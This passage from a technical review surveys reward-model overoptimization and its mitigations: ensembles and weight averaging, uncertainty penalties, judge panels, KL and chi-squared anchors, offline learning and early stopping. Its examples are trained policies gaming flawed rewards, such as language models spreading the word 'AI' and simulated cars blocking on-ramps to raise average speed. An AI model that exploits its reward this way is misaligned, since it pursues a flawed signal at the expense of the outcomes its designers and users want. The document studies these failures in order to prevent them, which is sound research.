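Ramé and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified network. If a fraction *p* of training runs learn to use some feature of a summary, averaging the scores of many ensemble members gives that feature a weight proportional to *p*, while averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to *p*². A useful feature that 90% of runs learn would get 0.9 from averaging scores and 0.81 from averaging parameters. An accidental feature that 20% of runs learn would get 0.2 from averaging scores and 0.04 from averaging parameters. Averaging parameters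 instead of scores therefore raises the ratio of the useful feature's weight to the accidental one's from 4.5 to about 20.

However, if the judge consistently rewards length, nearly every run will learn to prefer longer responses. This preference has a *p* close to 1, so neither method removes it, and parameter averaging strengthens it relative to useful features that only some runs learn. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce a preference for length shared by all members. Because PaLM-L was also the labeller, the 79.4% is evidence that distillation error fell, but it can't show whether judge error did.

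In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) get variety within one network. They make eight copies of some of its layers, train the copies as "experts" that handle different inputs, and merge them into one set of layers. They used AlpacaFarm's human preference labels, and their gold signal was a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With a single small reward model, TinyLlama, the gold score rose early in training and then collapsed. The merged model gave higher gold scores, but they still declined after peaking. When training used four or six experts at a time, the merged model's scores were generally higher than those from four-seed ensembles and a three-member weight average. The single model was a weak baseline, though. On a separate set of helpfulness comparisons, the same kind of model was right on only 44.6% of pairs, which is below chance.

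### Penalising uncertainty

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Sun and colleagues had theirs output a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. They trained it on four public preference datasets, including AlpacaFarm's human labels. The reward during reinforcement learning is

$$\mu - \lambda u$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and *u* measures how much the response's range of likely scores overlaps with those of other recent responses. For two responses, the overlap is

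$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/(4v)}$$

where *d* is the difference between the two mean scores and *v* is the sum of the two variances.

The win rate of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model peaked around step 600 and then declined. With the penalty, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher.

Sun and colleagues also found that disagreement between five ordinary reward models was a poor indicator of unfamiliar material. The models disagreed about as much on everyday chat as on legal questions, mathematics, and Chinese and Japanese text, which were far from the training data. Sun and colleagues' own measure was clearly higher for the unfamiliar material.

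The overlap formula has a possible weakness. If two responses both have a σ of 1, the overlap is 1 when their mean scores are equal but only 0.14 when one scores 4 points higher. So when the policy first produces an exploit that scores far above everything else, the penalty may be smaller than for an ordinary response, unless the reward model also gives the exploit a large σ. The scores overlap again once most recent responses use the exploit, but the policy has already learned it by then.

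An uncertainty penalty also doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently wrong. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, their model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell. With nearly all of them reversed, the model was confident in the wrong preferences. A measure of how consistent the labels are should behave this way, so designers can't treat low uncertainty as evidence that the labels are right.

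### A bias that robust reward models kept

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report the clearest failure of this approach in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give some answers that were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI", and others that were unhelpful or harmful and didn't use the word. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers formed the labelled pairs. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%.

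Training with an ordinary reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. The researchers then tried three reward models designed to resist such exploits. The first averages the weights of several reward models, as Ramé and colleagues proposed. The second, InfoRM, limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, to remove features that don't help predict the label. The third, RRM, adds training pairs that include answers to other prompts, so that irrelevant features become less useful.

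| Reward model | Prefers the version with "AI" when content is similar | Highest share of answers with "AI" in training | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight average | 96.8% | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

The ordinary reward model preferred the version with "AI" 76.9% of the time, so averaging weights made this preference stronger. The squared term in Ramé and colleagues' explanation may be why. The word separated good answers from bad ones in so many pairs that nearly every run would have learned it, and averaging mostly removed features that only some runs had learned. Hahm and colleagues didn't test this explanation. InfoRM and RRM somewhat reduced the use of the word, but the answers also improved much less.

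When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward models' preference for the word was therefore distillation error, although every member of the weight average shared it. They had all been trained on the same pairs, in which the word and good content appeared together, so the labels could not show which of the two GPT-4.1 was rewarding. Training every member on the same pairs can thus be as much of a problem as using the same judge for all of them.

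Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had not been trained on these pairs, and all four usually gave higher scores to the version without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-*n* sampling with these models still made "AI" more common, because the policy's good answers happened to contain it.

Retraining the reward model eventually slowed the spread of "AI" considerably, but the improvement in the answers slowed considerably too. In each of five rounds, GPT-4.1 labelled new answers from the best policy so far, and a new policy trained on the updated reward model. By the fifth round, both answers contained "AI" in 65% of all labelled pairs, up from 3%, so the word was much less useful for predicting the winner.

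The experiment shows what can happen when a habit goes with good quality, but it doesn't measure how often the two go together. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this arises in ordinary training. When they made the answers with "AI" only slightly better than the others, choosing the best of 16 raised the word's share from 11% to 33%, but the share didn't rise when the quality was similar. GPT-4.1 also judged that the answers improved as the word spread, so this wasn't overoptimization in the strict sense, where results get worse.

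### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reduce judge error, which changing the seed can't do. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 20%. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used to check a rubric grader suggests that real judges fall between these two cases, since its members agreed with one another more than they seemed to agree with experts.

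A panel of judges would not have prevented the spread of the word "AI". GPT-4.1's rankings correlated only moderately with those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.48 and 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1). But Gemini's ranking matched GPT-4.1's on 99.8% of the pairs where GPT-4.1 had ranked an answer with "AI" first and one without it last, and Claude's matched on 99.4%. People also chose answers with the word as best far more often than as worst. The judges were right about these pairs, so replacing one judge with another or having them all vote would have produced nearly the same labels.

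### Pooling labels or keeping one model per judge

When judges disagree, how designers combine them matters. Suppose three judges compare answers that are identical except that one ends with a confident closing sentence. Judge A prefers the answer with the sentence 90% of the time, and judges B and C each prefer it 40% of the time.

If the designers pool equal numbers of labels from each judge, the sentence wins 56.7% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.27 in its favour. The policy will learn to add the sentence, although two of the three judges tend to dislike it. Three almost indifferent judges can also produce 56.7%, so the pooled model can't distinguish that case from this disagreement.

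If the designers train a separate reward model on each judge's labels, the gaps are 2.20 for A and −0.41 for both B and C. The disagreement is still there to use:

| Method | Reward for the closing sentence |
|---|---|
| Pool the labels and train one model | 0.27 |
| Mean of three models | 0.46 |
| Median of three models | −0.41 |
| Minimum of three models | −0.41 |

The mean does worse than pooling here because judge A's strong preference produces a large score. Keeping the models separate therefore helps only if the designers combine their scores with a rule that limits the influence of one extreme member. The median does this without giving every judge a veto. With the minimum, one judge's low score can remove the reward for something the other two correctly rate highly.

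Separate reward models take more compute, because each judge has to label enough pairs to train one and all the models have to run during reinforcement learning. Motif's reward networks are small, so most of the extra compute would go to labelling.

Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on labels from different groups of labellers, but leave this as an extension of their method. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seeds, as did Fu and Xue in their ordinary ensembles. Hahm and colleagues used judges other than GPT-4.1 only to check its labels. These studies therefore don't show whether keeping a separate reward model for each judge delays or prevents overoptimization.

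A first test in NetHack could vary the prompts instead of the judges. It would need no new labels, because those from Motif's original and reworded prompts have been released. Researchers could train one reward model on each set, then compare an agent that receives the minimum of the two scores with an agent that receives the score of a single reward model trained on the pooled labels. Training several agents with different seeds in each condition would show whether any difference was more than chance.

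## KL penalties and anchors for agents trained from scratch

Ensembles change the reward the policy receives, whereas a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy. This penalty is the usual safeguard for language models, which start training with a reference worth staying close to. Most game-playing and robotic agents start with random parameters, so their designers need some other anchor.

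### The penalty for language models

Dubois and colleagues trained their assistants with PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *x* is an instruction, *y* is the policy's response, and π₀ is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The logarithm averages out to the KL divergence, and β sets its price. As in the robot example earlier, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescales the results.

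The starting model is a sensible reference because it already writes fluent answers, so most text it would almost never produce is bad. In these experiments it also wrote the labelled pairs, so the reward model is most likely to be accurate on the responses the penalty favours.

The KL penalty can't help when the starting model is as likely to write a bad response as a good one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, includes a short proof that the reward alone determines which of the two becomes more common in this case. Similarly, the policy incurs very little penalty for writing a padded summary that the starting model often writes.

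### What the penalty achieved

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a language model to combine given numbers to reach a target. When PPO ran without a KL penalty or top-p sampling (which excludes unlikely words), performance soon dropped to zero, while many wrong answers got high rewards. One of these answers came to 22 when the target was 24.

The KL penalty didn't prevent overoptimization in the AlpacaFarm runs. Dubois and colleagues tuned its coefficient β, settling on 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for the noisy simulated ones, but the win rate still peaked early and then fell.

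These penalties were weak compared with the rewards. If the starting model writes a strange response a million times less often than a normal one, the formula for the best policy makes the two equally common once the strange one's reward is 13.8β higher. That is a gap of 0.28 for the larger coefficient and 0.03 for the smaller. Both are less than the gap of 0.41 implied by a judge that prefers one response only 60% of the time. The researchers note that the right coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops.

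*WARM* also reports a collapse in control scores despite a KL penalty. The main runs used a coefficient of 0.003, and the summarisation policies reached KL divergences of up to about 1,000 from the starting model.

The researchers also tried coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. The larger one kept the policy closer to its starting point, but with the risk that the policy would learn too little. The best coefficient was lower with the averaged reward model than with a single reward model, because the policy could move further before its summaries got worse.

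Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty improves the best result a policy can reach or only slows it down. They trained policies with different penalty coefficients and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. All the policies followed the same curve, so a larger penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. It made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping the training early would have. The larger penalty did raise the small reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

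*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a much larger benefit. The experiment used a large reward model as the gold signal and a smaller one for training. The starting language model had a gold score of 16.4, which fell to 9.2 after training without a penalty and rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, since an unpenalised policy can keep training after its gold score peaks. The comparison didn't include an unpenalised policy stopped at its best checkpoint.

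A tight limit on KL divergence may also change which flaws the policy exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers language models trained directly on preference pairs. As KL divergence grew, the models' quality as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had found. Models with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

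### Agents that start at random

A new NetHack agent's network usually gives every action a similar probability. If the designers use this starting policy as the reference, it is roughly the uniform policy *u*, which chooses each of *n* actions with probability 1/*n*. The KL divergence in any state is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/n} = \log n - H(\pi)$$

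where *H* is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Since log *n* is constant, penalising this divergence is the same as rewarding the agent for entropy. Designers often include an entropy bonus in PPO anyway, to keep the agent trying different actions.

Suppose an agent has 20 actions and chooses one of them 90% of the time and the others equally often. Its KL divergence from the uniform policy is 2.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whether the favourite action opens a door or kicks a pet. A KL penalty towards a random agent therefore penalises all equally consistent habits by the same amount, good or bad, whereas a penalty towards a fine-tuned language model penalises nonsense more than sensible text.

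### Small changes over long episodes

A better reference wouldn't remove the second difficulty, which is the length of the episodes. The divergence between two policies over a whole episode is the sum of their divergences at each step, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{episodes}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

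The environment's randomness cancels out of the KL divergence because it is the same for both policies. Even 0.01 nats per step adds up to 100 nats over an episode of 10,000 steps.

Suppose the reference policy walks along a corridor, going left or right with equal probability. A policy that goes right 57% of the time has a KL divergence from it of about 0.01 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the reference is typically within 100 or 200 steps of where it started, while the other policy is about 1,400 steps to the right, where the reference would practically never go. Even a KL budget of 10 nats for the whole episode would allow a drift of about 450 steps. So a policy can be almost identical to its reference at every step and still reach states where the reward model has never been tested.

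*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that PPO's clipping is meant to limit the size of each update. It doesn't limit the total change over many updates, because each one starts from the policy the last one produced. An action whose probability rises by 10% per update goes from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty in only 97 updates. ONI's two billion steps contain nearly 490,000 batches of 4,096 steps.

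PPO's clipping slows an agent's drift from its starting model but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. Gao and colleagues point out that keeping updates small makes the KL divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly. This also appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they couldn't identify.

### Staying close to an existing policy

The most direct substitute for a fine-tuned language model is a policy cloned from demonstrations. The designers record states *s* and the demonstrators' actions *a*, then train a network to minimise

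$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log \pi_0(a \mid s)\right]$$

and use the result as the reference in an ordinary KL penalty. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar (2019) trained with a penalty for leaving a policy cloned from human games. Its main reward was for winning, which is much harder to exploit than a learned score.

The quality of the demonstrations limits how well a clone can perform. In Venkataraman and colleagues' simulated drawer task, simple clones succeeded 100% of the time when trained on expert recordings, 88% when trained on recordings of a partly trained robot, and 4% when trained on random movements.

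Clones can also fail in unfamiliar situations. On a physical robot, a more advanced clone learned to pull a sleeve over people's arms. It worked well on a manikin but covered only 32% of a robot arm with a different shape, because it kept moving forward instead of following the forearm. Penalizing an agent for departing from such a clone's behavior would do the most harm in situations where the agent needed to find better behavior.

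The policies that collected the labelled data are another possible reference. Their behaviour is what the reward model learned from, so its scores should be most reliable nearby. With *k* saved policies, the designers could use the average

$$\pi_0(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

This needs no human demonstrations, but the designers have to save the policies and run them, or a copy distilled from them, throughout training. Motif's published recordings wouldn't be enough to clone the policies afterwards, because the recordings don't include actions.

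The agent would also pick up the reference policy's faults. If it stayed close to the policies that generated Motif's recordings, it would probably learn to kill its pet, as agents trained on the game score usually do.

ONI and RL-VLM-F have no earlier policy to use as a reference, since they label the learning agent's own experience. They could instead use an earlier version of the same agent and replace it regularly. Ackermann and colleagues did this for summaries and got better results than with a fixed reference. But neither a reference that follows the agent nor PPO's clipping limits how far the agent can eventually move from its starting policy.

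### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for differing from the reference policy in the states it visits, rather than in its actions. In one of their examples, which simulates a diabetes patient, the proxy (the imperfect reward used in training) overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

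Their method compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ is the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends in each state taking each action. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right]$$

where *J* is its average proxy reward and μ₀ is the reference's occupancy measure. The chi-squared divergence χ² punishes rare states much more severely than KL divergence does. If the agent spends half its time in places that the reference visits once in a million steps, the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is about 6, while χ² is about 250,000.

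The method comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference's behaviour, and let *G* be a policy's gain over the reference, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the correlation ρ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, the true gain must be at least 1 when χ² is 4. The lower bound falls to −1.25 when χ² is 25, so the policy may have become worse. The theory sets λ to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so λ is still 0.44 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9.

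Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a large environment, so the researchers estimate it during training:

1. They collect experience from the current policy and from the reference.
2. A discriminator network learns to tell the two apart. Its output *d* for a state and action estimates the logarithm of μ_π/μ₀.
3. They subtract a penalty proportional to *eᵈ* from the reward at each step.
4. PPO updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

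They tested this in four environments with hand-written proxies. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and cars raised it by blocking a motorway's on-ramps. In a small gridworld, the robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomato plants appeared watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

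| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented disastrous results in every environment, but it barely changed the result in the pandemic simulation and made glucose control slightly worse than the reference. The χ² penalty on states and actions achieved about 86% of the possible improvement in glucose control, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. Penalising states alone was less reliable. With KL divergence, that penalty did well in the median traffic run but varied enormously between seeds.

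These figures are for the best coefficient in each case, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward. Designers using a judge would have to choose λ with a gold signal or an estimate of ρ. However, the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of coefficients than the penalties on actions.

For single responses from a language model, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, χ² had a slightly higher gold score than KL (16.9 against 16.8) and varied less between seeds.

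### Learning only from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning removes new experience altogether. Venkataraman and colleagues used their distilled reward model to score every recorded step, then trained the policy with implicit Q-learning, which never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the recordings. The policy imitates recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, by maximising

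$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}\,\log\pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here *Q* estimates the return after taking the recorded action, and *V* estimates what a good recorded action would achieve in that state. With an η of 3, an action that beats *V* by 1 gets about 20 times the weight of one that only matches it. The exponential weight plays the same role as in the best policy for a language model, except that the recorded behaviour replaces the starting model.

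In the drawer task, how much the reward mattered depended on the recordings. In the fourth column, every step had the same reward.

| Recordings | True reward | Distilled reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Partly trained robot | 95% | 85% | 84% |
| Expert robot | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The distilled reward was very useful with recordings of random movements. With the other recordings, the policy did about as well when every step had the same reward, so good results there are weak evidence of the quality of the judge's labels.

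The researchers also replaced the judge's labels with labels from the true reward and made some of them wrong.

| Recordings | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 99% | 51% | 0% |
| Partly trained robot | 52% | 16% | 1% |
| Expert robot | 99% | 99% | 92% |

When 75% of the labels are wrong, the reward mostly favours the worse image. Expert recordings protected the policy even then, because they contained little bad behaviour to imitate. The partly trained robot's recordings didn't, and success fell to 1%, although a constant reward had led to 84%. Staying within the data thus limits the policy to things that the recorded robot did, including its failures. (Some of the figures are odd. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, yet they led to 51% success with random movements.)

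The method also worked on the physical dressing task, with 485 recorded attempts and 4,000 comparisons by GPT-4o. The judge made some clear mistakes, such as judging that the person was already dressed. Even so, the policy covered 83% of the unfamiliar robot arm, compared with the clone's 32%. This is the best evidence outside language models for combining an anchor with a reward distilled from a judge. But the researchers report only the policies' final performance, so it isn't clear whether longer training would have led to overoptimization. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline methods can prevent policies from exploiting a faulty reward.

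### Lowering the reward for unfamiliar inputs

A cautious reward can discourage the policy from exploiting unfamiliar inputs without restricting its actions. Penalising disagreement within an ensemble is one way to do this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for language models that train with a KL penalty:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

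where the average is over the rewards that a response might deserve, and β is the KL coefficient. Suppose a response deserves either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The cautious reward is 0.95 when β is 10, 0.57 when β is 1, and 0.07 when β is 0.1. A strong KL penalty therefore allows the designers to use something close to the average, while a weak one calls for something close to the worst case. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, so it can't supply the range of possible rewards that the formula needs.

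*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to stop overrating unfamiliar responses. In its experiments, language models trained with this reward model needed no KL penalty. They could move far from the reference policy without exploiting the reward model, whereas the original reward model was easy to exploit. If this also worked for agents, they would no longer need a reference policy, but the evidence comes only from text.

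ONI's lookup table is a crude version of the same idea for NetHack, since a caption gets zero reward until the judge has labelled it. Zero is a cautious default only if other rewards are mostly positive, as they are in ONI and Motif. If labelled captions often had negative rewards, an agent could gain by seeking out unlabelled ones.

### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no reference policy, only a gold signal and saved checkpoints. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning gives some idea of how precise the timing has to be. Their formula, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, has its peak at

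$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

This β is a parameter of the curve, not the KL coefficient. At *k* times the best distance, the policy keeps a fraction *k*(1 − log *k*) of its best gain. It keeps 95% at half the best KL divergence, 92% at twice that divergence and 61% at four times. At about 7.4 times the best divergence, the gain falls to zero.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Under the paper's fitted reward curve, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late, since training for half the best number of steps would keep 85% of the maximum gain and training for twice that number would keep 61%.

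Stopping when the gold score first drops makes sense only if the score has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection by an imperfect reward gets stronger. But that turning point can be a low point, after which quality improves. The proof covers methods that choose among a fixed model's responses, such as best-of-*n* sampling, rather than agents that learn in a game.

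A NetHack agent's results could easily dip and recover as it learns to survive on a new level, so its designers would do better to keep training for a while after a drop and then go back to the best checkpoint. Early stopping also ends the learning of every skill, so if the agent learns to farm one message before it learns to fight, the best checkpoint may still be a poor player.

### The conflict with exploration

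Designers give an agent a learned reward so that it will reach states it wouldn't find by itself, but most anchors penalize it for going there. Motif's agents sometimes far outperformed the agents that supplied the labelled observations, and a strong penalty for deviating from those agents' behaviour would have made that harder.

| Anchor | Tests with a reward distilled from a judge's labels | Effect on exploration |
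|---|---|---|
| KL penalty for leaving a fine-tuned model | Language models | Makes rare responses expensive |
| KL penalty for leaving a cloned policy | Apparently none | Favours what the demonstrators did |
| KL penalty for leaving the policies that collected the data | Only language models whose starting model wrote the pairs | Favours what those policies did, including their faults |
| Penalty on visited states | Apparently none; tests used hand-written rewards | Makes places that the reference never visits prohibitively expensive |
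| Offline learning | Simulated and physical robots | Allows no new experience |
| Lower reward for unfamiliar inputs | Apparently none for agents, though ONI's lookup table is similar | Allows new behaviour but doesn't encourage it |
| Early stopping | Language models | No effect until training ends |

Giving up exploration may be reasonable for a robot that could damage something, if plenty of recordings are available. A conservative reward and early stopping seem more suitable for a NetHack agent that starts with a random policy, because the agent can still follow the task reward into unfamiliar places.

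A penalty on the distribution of messages, instead of full game states, might reduce the conflict. New rooms and tactics can cause errors in Motif's reward model only by changing the messages. The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues would still apply, in a limited form, to Motif's reward before it is divided by counts. If a numerical score can represent the judge's preferences, that score would replace the true reward in the guarantee, which would then cover distillation error but not judge error.

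Such a penalty would also discourage loops. Suppose "The door opens." makes up 0.1% of the messages in the recordings, and an agent triggers it repeatedly for reward until it makes up half of the messages the agent receives. The χ² divergence would be about 250, even though the message already appears in the recordings. The penalty would still discourage an agent from reaching deep levels that have their own messages, so the designers would have to weaken it or update the recordings as the agent improved. Nobody appears to have tried this.
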